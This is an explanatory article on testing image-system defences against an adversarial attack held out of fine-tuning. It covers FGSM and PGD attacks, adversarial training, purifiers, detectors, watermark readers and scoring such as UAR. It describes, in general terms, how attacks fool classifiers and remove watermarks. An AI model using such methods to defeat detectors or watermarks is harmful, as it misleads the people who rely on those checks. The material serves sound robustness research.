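# Testing an image defence on an attack held out of its fine-tuning

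## What is a held-out attack test?

A held-out attack test measures how well a defence for an image system works against a type of manipulated image left out of its fine-tuning. Developers gather several methods of making such images, fine-tune the defence on all but one, and test it on the one they left out. The system may be a classifier that names the object in a photograph, a face recognition check, a detector of fakes or a program that reads watermarks. The test is part of adversarial robustness, the branch of machine learning that studies inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

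### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural image x and a distance measure D, a changed image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Here ε (epsilon) is the distortion size. The definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true content alone, so a picture of a black swan still shows a black swan and any other label is a mistake.

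To find x′, the attacker turns ordinary training around. Training relies on a loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label little probability, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring that number down. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, the set of changes to the pixels, and y is the correct label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence, takes many smaller steps:

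1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the distortion size around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and move every value a small amount α that way.
3. Put any value that has left the allowed range back at the nearest allowed point (the projection), then return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, for a limit on each pixel value, one round is

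$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value climbs to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there, because the projection undoes every further step. (The method is "descent" only on the negative of the loss.)

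Distance limits come in several forms. An L-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel value, so the whole image may shift slightly. An L2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels more than others. An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) gives an example of an L-infinity limit in which each colour value changes by at most 32. A person can still classify the resulting picture, but a standard network misclassifies it with high confidence. Papers usually use much smaller limits, such as 4/255 or 8/255.

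The distortion size is only one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Without a threat model, as Carlini and colleagues point out, no experiment can properly contradict a claim of robustness. On the attacker's knowledge, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none beyond submitting images and reading the answers. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the target model computes the images on a substitute model and then uses them against the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it.

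### What counts as an attack generator

"Generator" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean an optimisation algorithm with no learned parts of its own, such as PGD, or a trained network. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier attacks that used variational autoencoders and a StarGAN, which are both networks that produce images. An image-generating model can also make the whole attack image, as with a deepfake that someone presents to a face check. Some generators are physical. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. It also reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including deepfakes, pictures or videos of other people, and masks, to which a limit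 on pixel changes does not naturally apply.

In a held-out test, an attack generator is any procedure that produces attack images. Defenders also use the word "generator" for networks that redraw an incoming image to clean it.

What counts as a different generator is partly a matter of choice. In *MAPE* (2026), generators differ in the model the attacker uses to compute the images. The researchers trained one version of their defence only on attack images computed with the network ResNet-34, and it worked significantly less well against images computed with ShuffleNet-V2. More often, generators differ in their algorithm or type of distortion. Attacks that share a mechanism form an attack family. FGSM and PGD under the same L-infinity limit belong to the same family, but an attack that bends the image as if it were printed on rubber does not.

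### The defences

The most direct defence is to train the classifier itself on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part adjusts the model to lower the loss on the resulting images, averaged over the data (the symbol 𝔼). Because the model changes throughout training, developers usually run the attack's generator inside the training loop to make new attack images as they go. Training on a fixed folder of attack images would be weaker. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, though it requires heavy computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on untouched images.

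A purifier, or restorer, cleans an image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) lists not having to retrain the classifier as a benefit of this approach. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) states the aim as c(g(x + δ)) = c(x), where c is the classifier, g the purifier, x the original image and δ the change made by the attack. The classifier should give the cleaned image the same label as the original, even if the two images differ. Many purifiers are generative models trained only on ordinary images, but developers can also fine-tune a purifier on attacked ones. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) corrupt each incoming image with random masks, and in some versions noise, then have the purifier rebuild it and pass the result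 to a frozen classifier. They use the classifier's errors to correct the purifier. They fine-tuned on FGSM images and tested on several other attacks, including one that moves pixels instead of changing their values.

A detector scores each image for how likely it is that somebody has tampered with it, without trying to recover the right label. The operator rejects images that score above some threshold.

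A watermark reader looks for a hidden mark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which an encoder adds the mark to an AI-generated picture after the picture is made, and a matching decoder later checks for it. An attacker may try to destroy the mark while keeping the picture presentable. These attacks vary widely in strength, even within a family. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) covers two that regenerate the image; one removed the mark from 2 of 186 images and the other from 334 of 500.

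### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been trained, often on a much larger collection of images, and continues training it on a narrower task, whereas training from scratch starts with random parameters. Fine-tuning is attractive partly because it takes less computation. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) reported that it cut the computation for adversarial training by a factor of 8 to 10. More recently, the experiments in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tune CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, on PGD images made in just two steps at a distortion size of 1/255.

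Fine-tuning on attacks can also leave a model inaccurate even on unaltered images, which matters for any later test. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models, which have no resistance to attack, on PGD images at a fixed distortion size of 4/255. One of them, a vision transformer learning to tell aircraft types apart, ended with 6.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The same model reached 58.6% when the distortion started at zero and increased gradually. A model with 6.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs would also fail on a held-out attack, but not because the attack was unfamiliar.

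### The scores

Clean accuracy (or standard accuracy) is the share of untouched test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. Lin and colleagues report 90.62% clean and 72.85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used AutoAttack, a strong bundle of white-box and black-box methods, at 8/255. They tested on 512 randomly chosen images, so the robust figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. A more basic limitation is that robust accuracy under a named attack is an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might find errors that the first one missed.

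Detectors need other measures because they output a score, and the result depends on where the operator sets the threshold. AUC (also AUROC), the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms, doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked attack image scores higher than a randomly picked genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. An operator still has to choose a threshold, so researchers also report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of attack images the detector catches when the threshold lets it flag, say, only 1% of genuine ones. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* emphasises the detection rates at 1% and 0.1% false positives, for settings where false alarms are critical. For a service that checks a million genuine images a day, those false-positive rates mean 10,000 and 1,000 false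 alarms. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ considerably in how many attacks they catch at such low false-positive rates. The same measures work for a watermark reader, where a detection means finding the mark and a false positive means finding it in an unmarked image.

### Fine-tuning on A, B and C, testing on D

Suppose a developer has four attacks on a photograph classifier: FGSM, PGD under an L-infinity limit, PGD under an L2 limit, and an elastic attack, which warps the image. The developer divides the photographs into a fine-tuning set and a test set, and fine-tunes the classifier on the first set with every attack except the elastic one. The developer doesn't use the elastic attack to choose any settings either. The developer then freezes the classifier and runs all four attacks on the test photographs. The elastic attack is the held-out attack, and the other three are the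 seen attacks. The seen-unseen gap is robust accuracy on the seen attacks minus robust accuracy on the held-out attack.

Published figures show how the subtraction works, with a single seen attack in place of three. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a later version of the 2019 paper by Kang and colleagues, tested a ResNet-50 classifier after adversarial training under an L-infinity limit. It kept 38.9% accuracy against PGD of that type and 11.8% against the elastic attack, a gap of 27.1 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.0% and 4.4% on the same two attacks. So the training did help a little against warping, and the gap does not seem to come from the elastic attack simply being the harsher of the two, since the undefended network did slightly better against it. (These models predate 2025, and the numbers serve only to illustrate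 the calculation.)

Two things can be new to the defence in such a test, the photograph and the attack, which gives four combinations:

| | Seen attacks (A, B, C) | Held-out attack (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs from the fine-tuning set** | Training score: how well the defence fits its own material | Old photographs under a new attack: useful for diagnosis, but familiar pictures may flatter the defence |
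| **New photographs** | Ordinary test set | Held-out attack test |

A held-out attack test evaluates a defence on new photographs altered by an attack that was not used in fine-tuning. An ordinary test set also has new photographs but uses the same attacks as fine-tuning, so it can reveal that the defence has memorised its pictures, but not that it has merely learned the traces those attacks leave behind.

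*NeuroTrace* (2026), which tests a detector that examines activity inside the network under attack, includes examples of both. The researchers first trained on 800 genuine and 800 attacked examples from one attack and tested on 200 more of each. They also trained one detector on a mixture of attacks and tested it on each attack in turn. Both designs belong in the ordinary cell, so the researchers decline to call the mixed detector "attack-agnostic". Only their tests that trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse, belong in the held-out cell.

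*FeatureLens* (2025) reports tests in which a detector is trained on one attack and tested on another. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack (which searches for a very small perturbation) and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of transferable attack images. All of these pairings count as held-out tests, but some are probably harder than others. For a detector trained on FGSM, PGD is probably an easier test than DAmageNet because it is more closely related to FGSM.

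## Why reserve an attack for testing instead of training on it?

Withholding an attack looks wasteful. A developer who has working code for an elastic attack could fine-tune on it, and the product would probably resist that attack better. The argument for keeping it back runs as follows:

1. Once a system is in use, people attack it with methods that its developers did not have.
2. Fine-tuning on a set of attacks can teach a defence to recognise the traces of those attacks without making it robust in general.
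3. Both kinds of defence score well on the seen attacks, so the developer needs an attack from outside the set to tell them apart.

### Attackers change their methods

Ad blocking shows how attackers adapt to a defence. The usual blockers compare page code and web addresses with shared lists, and publishers rewrite their code to get round the lists. Some blockers therefore began to look for things the user sees, such as the "Sponsored" caption on a Facebook post. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook responded by scrambling the code behind the caption, which made the caption harder for blockers to find without changing how it looked on screen. Adblock Plus then started Sentinel, a project that uses a neural network to find ads in screenshots, where scrambled code makes no difference.

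The researchers built the next round of attacks themselves. They altered the pixels of ads, logos and ordinary page content, and fooled seven visual ad detectors every time. These were laboratory attacks, although Kaufmann and colleagues cite the work for the claim that advertisers already use perturbed pixels against ad blockers. The study documents only scrambled page code in actual use. Even so, a developer who had collected every code trick up to that point would have had no examples of the pixel attacks.

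### Label leaking

In an early case, a defence trained on FGSM images learned the traces of that attack. FGSM alters an image to raise the loss for its correct label, so the pattern it adds to a picture of a dog depends partly on the label "dog". A network trained on enough of these patterns can learn to read the label from them.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each batch of 32 photographs, they replaced 16 with attacked versions, computed afresh on the current network at random distortion sizes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. When tested on 50,000 other photographs, the network trained on fast gradient sign method (FGSM) images classified 76.6% of the untouched photographs correctly, but 88.7% of the FGSM versions at a distortion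 size of 8. A real attack should not make photographs easier to classify, and they called this effect label leaking.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a single-step attack that ignores the correct label and moves the image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. The network scored 77.3% on untouched photographs and 73.4% on attacked ones. When the attack repeated the same kind of step many times, a network trained this way scored only 3.0%, against 1.8% for a network with no defence. The score on the single-step attack used in training gave no indication of this drop of about 70 points.

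Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause of label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues found that it vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even then. Its explanation is that, after single-step training, a small step in the attack's direction can lower the loss. If so, the network has made the attack less effective, and the attacked images may not contain a hidden label.

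Label leaking can also be too slight to notice. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits, they found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy was still lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and nobody had spotted the problem.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why a good score on a single-step attack can mean so little. Training on FGSM images lowers the loss on those images, and it can do so in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no allowed change produces a high loss. Or it may end up in a state where

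$$L(\theta,\, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here the FGSM image causes little loss, although other images within the same distortion size cause much more. Training has made the attack less effective without making the classifier more robust. The loss curves so sharply around each photograph that a single gradient doesn't reliably point towards the higher-loss images.

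They checked this on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack, using 10,000 photographs and a distortion size of 16/256. The single-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of the photographs. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient, within the same total distortion size, raised the error rate to 64.8%. Images computed on another network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% errors. A transfer attack that does more damage than the same attack with full access to the target is a warning sign. On an ordinary Inception v3, the attack with full access caused 69.6% errors and transferred images caused at most 43.8%, which is the expected order.

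Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attack images from other networks. Because training does not change those networks, it cannot weaken the attacks computed on them. For the final test, they set aside three more networks, computed five attacks on each and on all three together, and reported the most damaging of the 20. In this early held-out test, the main new element was the network used to compute the attack.

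| Inception v3, error rates | Untouched photographs | White-box single-step attack | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble training with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

A developer who chose between the two defended networks by their results on the white-box single-step attack, which both had been trained on, would have picked the one that did worse against attacks from the held-out networks. But even after ensemble training, white-box attacks with several steps, or with the random first step, caused about as many errors as before.

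### The same failure in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run into this problem when they use single-step attacks to save computation, and now call it catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy against PGD typically drops to 0% within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM climbs rapidly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from random starting points at 16/255. The final network scored 76.62% against FGSM and 0% against PGD. An earlier version, saved before the collapse, scored 34.31% against FGSM and 26.01% against ten-step PGD. They compare the FGSM patterns to backdoor triggers, patterns planted in training data so that a network gives a preset answer whenever they appear in an input.

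Fine-tuning may be less prone to this collapse than training from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer that had already gone through adversarial training. Fine-tuning on FGSM images took about a quarter of the time of fine-tuning on PGD images, and accuracy against PGD was only 0.39 points lower at a distortion size of 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. When they adjusted all the parameters, overfitting began at 12/255. A developer who starts from a robust model and keeps to the usual distortion sizes may therefore never see the collapse, but would need an attack other than FGSM to confirm that. PGD is enough for this, although it belongs to the same family as FGSM and doesn't test robustness to, say, an elastic attack.

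### What a held-out score estimates

What a developer would like to know is how accurate the system will be against the attacks it is going to meet. Kaufmann and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S^{A}_{x}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier, 𝒟 is the source of labelled photographs, and 𝒜 is a distribution over attacks, which gives the probability of meeting each one. S is the set of images that attack A can make from photograph x. The term in brackets is 1 if the classifier classifies every image in S correctly and 0 otherwise. The formula averages this term over photographs and attacks.

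Nobody knows 𝒜 for a real system. In their benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues substituted eight equally weighted attacks for it. The ResNet-50 from the earlier elastic example, trained under an L-infinity limit, averaged 10.0% on them. Its scores ranged from 0.7% against an attack that overlays coloured polygons to 23.9% against one that overlays a wood-grain pattern. A developer with only one of the eight attacks to hold out could have reported any of those scores. More test photographs would make the score for that attack more precise, but the developer would still have sampled only one attack.

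A single held-out attack can stand in for future attacks if it and they are independent draws from the same distribution 𝒜. The score is then a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their method, and often after they have seen the defence. An ad blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and try several methods against it before publishing anything. An attacker who could pick from the eight benchmark attacks would hold the ResNet-50 to 0.7% or less, since a different attack may work best on each photograph. (Attackers who design a new method around the defence are a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

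A defence can have high average accuracy over many attacks and still fail badly against some of them. In a 2017 competition that Tramèr and colleagues describe, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy over the attacks that other teams submitted, but fell to 11.8% on some of them. Sampling can give a reasonable estimate of the average, but it is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

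A theorem in the ensemble paper replaces the assumption of identical draws with one of similarity. In simplified form,

$$\big|\text{error on seen attacks} - \text{error on a future attack}\big| \;\le\; \text{discrepancy} + \text{sampling terms}$$

More training images shrink the sampling terms but not the discrepancy. Two classifiers may agree at different rates on images from a seen attack and on images from the future one. The discrepancy is the largest difference in agreement rate for any pair of classifiers, averaged over the seen attacks. The bound is mathematically sound but of little use for prediction, because nobody can compute the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet.

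### Which attack to withhold

Drawing the held-out attack at random fits the formula best, because the score then estimates the average over the developer's own collection. The weakness is that the collection may consist mostly of similar attacks. If eight of its ten attacks are variants of PGD, a random draw picks one of them four times out of five and leaves the other seven in the fine-tuning set.

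Another option is to withhold the attack that differs most from the rest. Kang and colleagues recommended this in 2019, after finding that L-infinity and L2 attacks gave very similar information about a model's robustness. This choice is the most likely to expose a defence that has only learned the traces of its training attacks. However, it probably underestimates average accuracy, because many future attacks will be variations on known ones. It also requires a way to measure how different two attacks are. One measure, suggested by the theorem above, is whether the models that do well against one attack also do well against the other. A developer can check this on existing models without using the defence under test.

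Holding out the newest attack imitates what happens after release. The developer fine-tunes on attacks published before some date and tests on one published later, whose inventors may well have had current defences in mind. But a new attack can be a minor change to an old one, in which case its later publication date makes the test look harder than it is.

The newest attack seems the best one to hold out when a product has active opponents, provided it works by a different mechanism from the attacks used in fine-tuning. For a claim of general robustness, the attack that differs most from those is the better test, regardless of its age.

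### Does withholding an attack weaken the product?

A product team may object that attackers can already use the withheld attack, so customers are exposed if the defence isn't fine-tuned on it. The usual reply is to withhold the attack only for the test, then retrain on everything before release. The held-out score then measures the training procedure, and the team assumes that the procedure will work as well when they retrain.

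That assumption can fail. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports three runs of the same FGSM recipe, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Two runs reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the third suffered catastrophic overfitting. Three runs are very few, and single-step training is unusually fragile, so other recipes may well vary less. But retraining for release changes the training attacks as well as the seed, and adding an attack can reduce robustness to others. The team can test the retrained model on new photographs under every attack it has, which would reveal a collapse like this one, but it can't repeat the held-out test because it has no held-out attack left.

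One way around this is to withhold two attacks, return one to the fine-tuning set after the first test, and keep the other to test the model that will ship. Benchmark designers divide attacks in a similar way. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside eight of their nineteen attacks for the main score and offer the other eleven for adjusting defences. Kang and colleagues, in the 2019 version, advise against training on the test attacks but encourage training on any others.

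The product still ships without training on one known attack. The team can measure how much protection this loses by fine-tuning a second version with the attack included and comparing the two on new photographs. If the second version is only slightly better, the team can release the first, which it has already tested. If the second is much better and customers are already facing that attack, releasing it is easier to justify, and the next published attack can serve as its held-out test.

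## How is the split built and scored?

Once a developer has chosen an attack to withhold, most of what remains is bookkeeping. The order of the work matters, though, because a decision made too late can let information about the held-out attack into the defence. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort the attacks into families.
2. Divide the source photographs into fine-tuning, development and test sets before attacking any of them.
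3. Assign each attack to fine-tuning, to validation (the choice of settings) or to the final test.
4. For a detector, write down a rule for setting the threshold that does not use the held-out attack.
5. Fine-tune the defence and the models to compare it with, apply the threshold rule, and freeze everything.
6. Run the held-out attack on the test photographs once.
7. Rotate: withhold a different attack, fine-tune a fresh defence and test again.

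### Families, photographs and roles

The developer has to decide which part of an attack's mechanism determines its family. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues built on ImageNet photographs, has nineteen attacks that all search with PGD but differ in what they search over. The elastic attack adjusts how far each part of the picture moves, the snow attack adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and the JPEG attack adjusts the numbers in a compressed image file. Grouping attacks by how they change the picture is more useful than grouping them by search method, because the defence receives only the picture. Grouping by search method would also put all nineteen in one family, leaving no other family to hold out.

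The developer has to divide the photographs before attacking them, because each one produces several attack images. If the developer instead attacks 1,000 photographs with A, B and C, then picks 80% of the 3,000 results at random for fine-tuning, about 992 photographs will have at least one version in the fine-tuning set. That leaves only about eight for testing D. Photographs of the same person, or frames from the same video, should also stay on the same side of the split.

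Fine-tuning attacks change the defence's parameters, while a validation attack only guides the developer's choices, such as when to stop training or which distortion size to train on. The validation attack should come from a different family than the fine-tuning attacks, because the settings that work best on seen attacks may not generalise. In the 2019 version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that raising the distortion size in L-infinity training kept improving the defence's score on L-infinity attacks after its average score on other attacks had begun to fall.

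ImageNet-UA provides a ready-made split, with eight core attacks for the final test and eleven others for tuning. Defenders may not use the core attacks for anything else. These are elastic, JPEG, snow, wood grain, coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), pixelation, a glitch effect and a noise pattern called Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them for variety and because they work on models of different sizes.

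The split separates individual attacks but not families of similar attacks, so a careful developer would make it stricter. Whirlpool, one of the eleven, twists parts of the picture, much as the elastic attack does. Another of the eleven overlays layers of noise in a similar way to Gabor. Someone who fine-tunes a defence on Whirlpool and then reports its elastic score should say that the attack was new but came from a familiar family.

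The developer also has to choose a distortion size for the held-out attack, and can do this without involving the defence by trying the attack on the untouched model and looking at the images. Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each image from their core attacks and took the majority vote. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. On Glitch, however, they were right on only 80.2% and marked another 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so some of a classifier's errors on Glitch are on images that people can't read reliably either.

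### Setting a detector's threshold

The threshold can be chosen with clean images alone. Choosing it with images from the held-out attack would give the detector the information that the test is meant to withhold.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold this way for SAEgis, its attack detector for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. SAEgis adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from 32,768 features, using only 64 at a time. Some of these features become more active when somebody has tampered with the image.

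The researchers divided each collection of clean images into 800 for choosing features, 100 for setting the threshold and 100 for the test. They compared the 800 with 100 attacked images and kept the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. An image's score, N(x), is the number of those features that are active, averaged over the patches into which the model divides the image. The threshold τ is the value that 2% of the clean development images exceed:

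$$\tau = \mathrm{Quantile}_{0.98}\,\{N(x) : x \text{ in the clean development set}\}$$

SAEgis flags any image that scores above τ. No attacked image enters this calculation, so the rule can stay the same whichever attack the developer withholds. (The rest of the set-up is less strict: the researchers chose the layer and the number of features with an attack that they later tested as unseen.)

The researchers write that this limits false alarms to 2% of clean images. That holds for the development images, but only roughly for new ones. If two out of 100 development images exceed a threshold, its real false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. With 2,000 development images, the likely range shrinks to about 1.5% to 2.6%. Clean images are usually easy to get, so there is little reason to use only 100.

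A bigger problem arises when the clean images change. In one test, the researchers set the threshold on everyday pictures and applied it to medical ones. A version of SAEgis that reads a single layer caught 92 of 100 attacked images, but only 69.1% of the images it flagged had been attacked. That means 41 false alarms on 100 clean images, where the target was two. Even unaltered medical images activated more of the chosen features. The development images should therefore come from the setting where the detector will be used, and the developer should report the false-alarm rate on the clean test images alongside the detection rate.

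Precision, the share of flagged images that are attacks, is a poor substitute for those two rates because it depends on how common attacks are. Half of the images in the SAEgis test were attacked. On a test set with that balance, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean images would have a precision of about 98%. If only one image in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 4%.

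### What to compare the defence with

A robust accuracy of 48% on a held-out attack could be a success or a failure, depending on what the model scored before fine-tuning and how well any model of that kind can do against the attack. Three comparison models help to determine which it is.

The untouched model is the one the developer started from. It gives the score without any defence, but it has had less training than the defended model, and none of it on attack images. Further training alone can change a model's accuracy under attack, for instance by making the model better at the task.

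To remove the difference in training, a clean-trained control gets the same photographs, number of passes and settings as the defence, but the photographs are unaltered. Khan and P (2026) built a control like this for a text classifier in *Antares-Smaug*. They fine-tuned the released model on 2,818 rows plus 761 extra rows. The extra rows were unchanged copies of existing rows for the control, and the same rows with attacks added for the defended models. The recipe and random seed were identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attacks.

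The third comparison is an all-attacks model, which the developer fine-tunes on every attack, including the held-out attack, D. Its score is an estimate of what the defence could have scored on D if it had been trained on it. The total number of training images should stay the same, so D's images replace some of those from A, B and C.

The following figures are invented:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy on held-out attack D |
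|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | 15% |
| Clean-trained control | Unaltered photographs | 22% |
| Defence | Attacks A, B and C | 48% |
| All-attacks model | Attacks A, B, C and D | 61% |

Compared with the untouched model, the defence gains 33 points. Seven of those come from further training on clean photographs, which leaves 26 for the attacks. The all-attacks model is 39 points above the control. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the attainable gain:

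$$\frac{48-22}{61-22} = \frac{26}{39} \approx 67\%$$

Fine-tuning on A, B and C thus achieved about two thirds of the improvement that including D would have given. The seen-unseen gap does not measure this. If the defence scores 70% on the seen attacks, the gap is 22 points, but the all-attacks model reaches only 61% on D, so at least part of the gap is due to D being a harder attack.

The percentage is less precise than it looks because it combines three measured scores. With 1,000 test photographs and independent errors, its 95% interval runs from about 57% to 76%. If the all-attacks model scored only 25%, the attainable gain would be three points, and the percentage would be almost entirely noise. It would then be better to report the three accuracies and say that this kind of training barely helps against D.

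A fair comparison must use the same attack on every model. In a white-box test, the developer runs the attack separately on each model with the same code, distortion size and number of steps, so the resulting image files can differ. In a transfer test, the developer can use the same files for every model.

Detectors need a different control, because a detector trained only on clean images has nothing to tell them apart from. A reasonable control is a detector trained on clean images and images with random noise of the same distortion size as the attacks. If it catches the held-out attack as well as the attack-trained detector does, the attack-trained detector has probably learned to detect any disturbance. That may still be useful, but the attack images in the fine-tuning set did not contribute much.

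### Testing once and rotating

If someone changes the defence after seeing its score on the held-out attack and then retests it on the same attack, that attack has become a validation attack, and the final test requires a different held-out attack.

Testing only once restricts changes to the defence. The developer may still strengthen the attack, which is often sensible, as long as they also run the stronger attack on the comparison models. Similarly, according to the catalogue summary of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the international standard for testing fake detection, biometric testers should search iteratively for the most effective fakes.

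The score depends heavily on which attack the developer holds out, so leave-one-attack-out testing repeats the procedure, holding out each attack once. Attacks from the same family should be held out together. Otherwise, the developer would be testing the defence on PGD after fine-tuning it on FGSM, a related attack.

If rotation makes elastic the validation attack in one round and the held-out attack in the next, the developer already knows which settings work against it. The simplest solution is to use one attack family only for validation, in every round. A developer with too few families for that can fix all the settings before the first round, or choose them again in each round using only that round's fine-tuning attacks.

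The clean-trained control and the all-attacks model do not depend on which attack is held out, so the developer trains each of them once. Holding out each of the six attack families in turn therefore takes eight training runs, six for the defences and two for the comparison models, instead of the 18 needed to retrain all three models each time. The six scores show how the result varies between attacks, but they carry less information than six independent experiments would, because any two of the defences share most of their fine-tuning attacks.

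### UAR: scoring against a trained reference

Training even one all-attacks model on large photographs can take a lot of compute. Kang, Sun and colleagues already did comparable training for the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA and published the reference values with their code, so others can score a new defence without doing adversarial training themselves.

The reference value is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy under attack A at distortion size ε among models trained on A. The researchers trained models at a range of distortion sizes, because the best training size is not always the size used in the test. The reference models for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, are all ResNet-50 networks.

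Unforeseen adversarial robustness, or UAR, compares a defence M with these references over six distortion sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of M under attack A at the given size. (The code page leaves out the factor of 100, so 73.7 appears there as 0.737.) With invented numbers, a calculation looks like this:

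| Distortion size | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the defence | 80 | 74 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 6 | 280 |
| ATA | 85 | 83 | 78 | 70 | 45 | 19 | 380 |

The UAR is 100 × 280/380 = 73.7. Over these six sizes, the defence has about 74% of the accuracy that training directly on the attack would have given.

The formula divides one sum by the other instead of averaging six separate ratios, which would give 65.3 here. Separate ratios become unstable when ATA is close to zero. For the JPEG attack at its largest size, the published ATA is 1.1%, so a defence with 2.2% accuracy there would have a ratio of 200%. In the sums, the same result adds only 2.2 points to a total that can reach several hundred.

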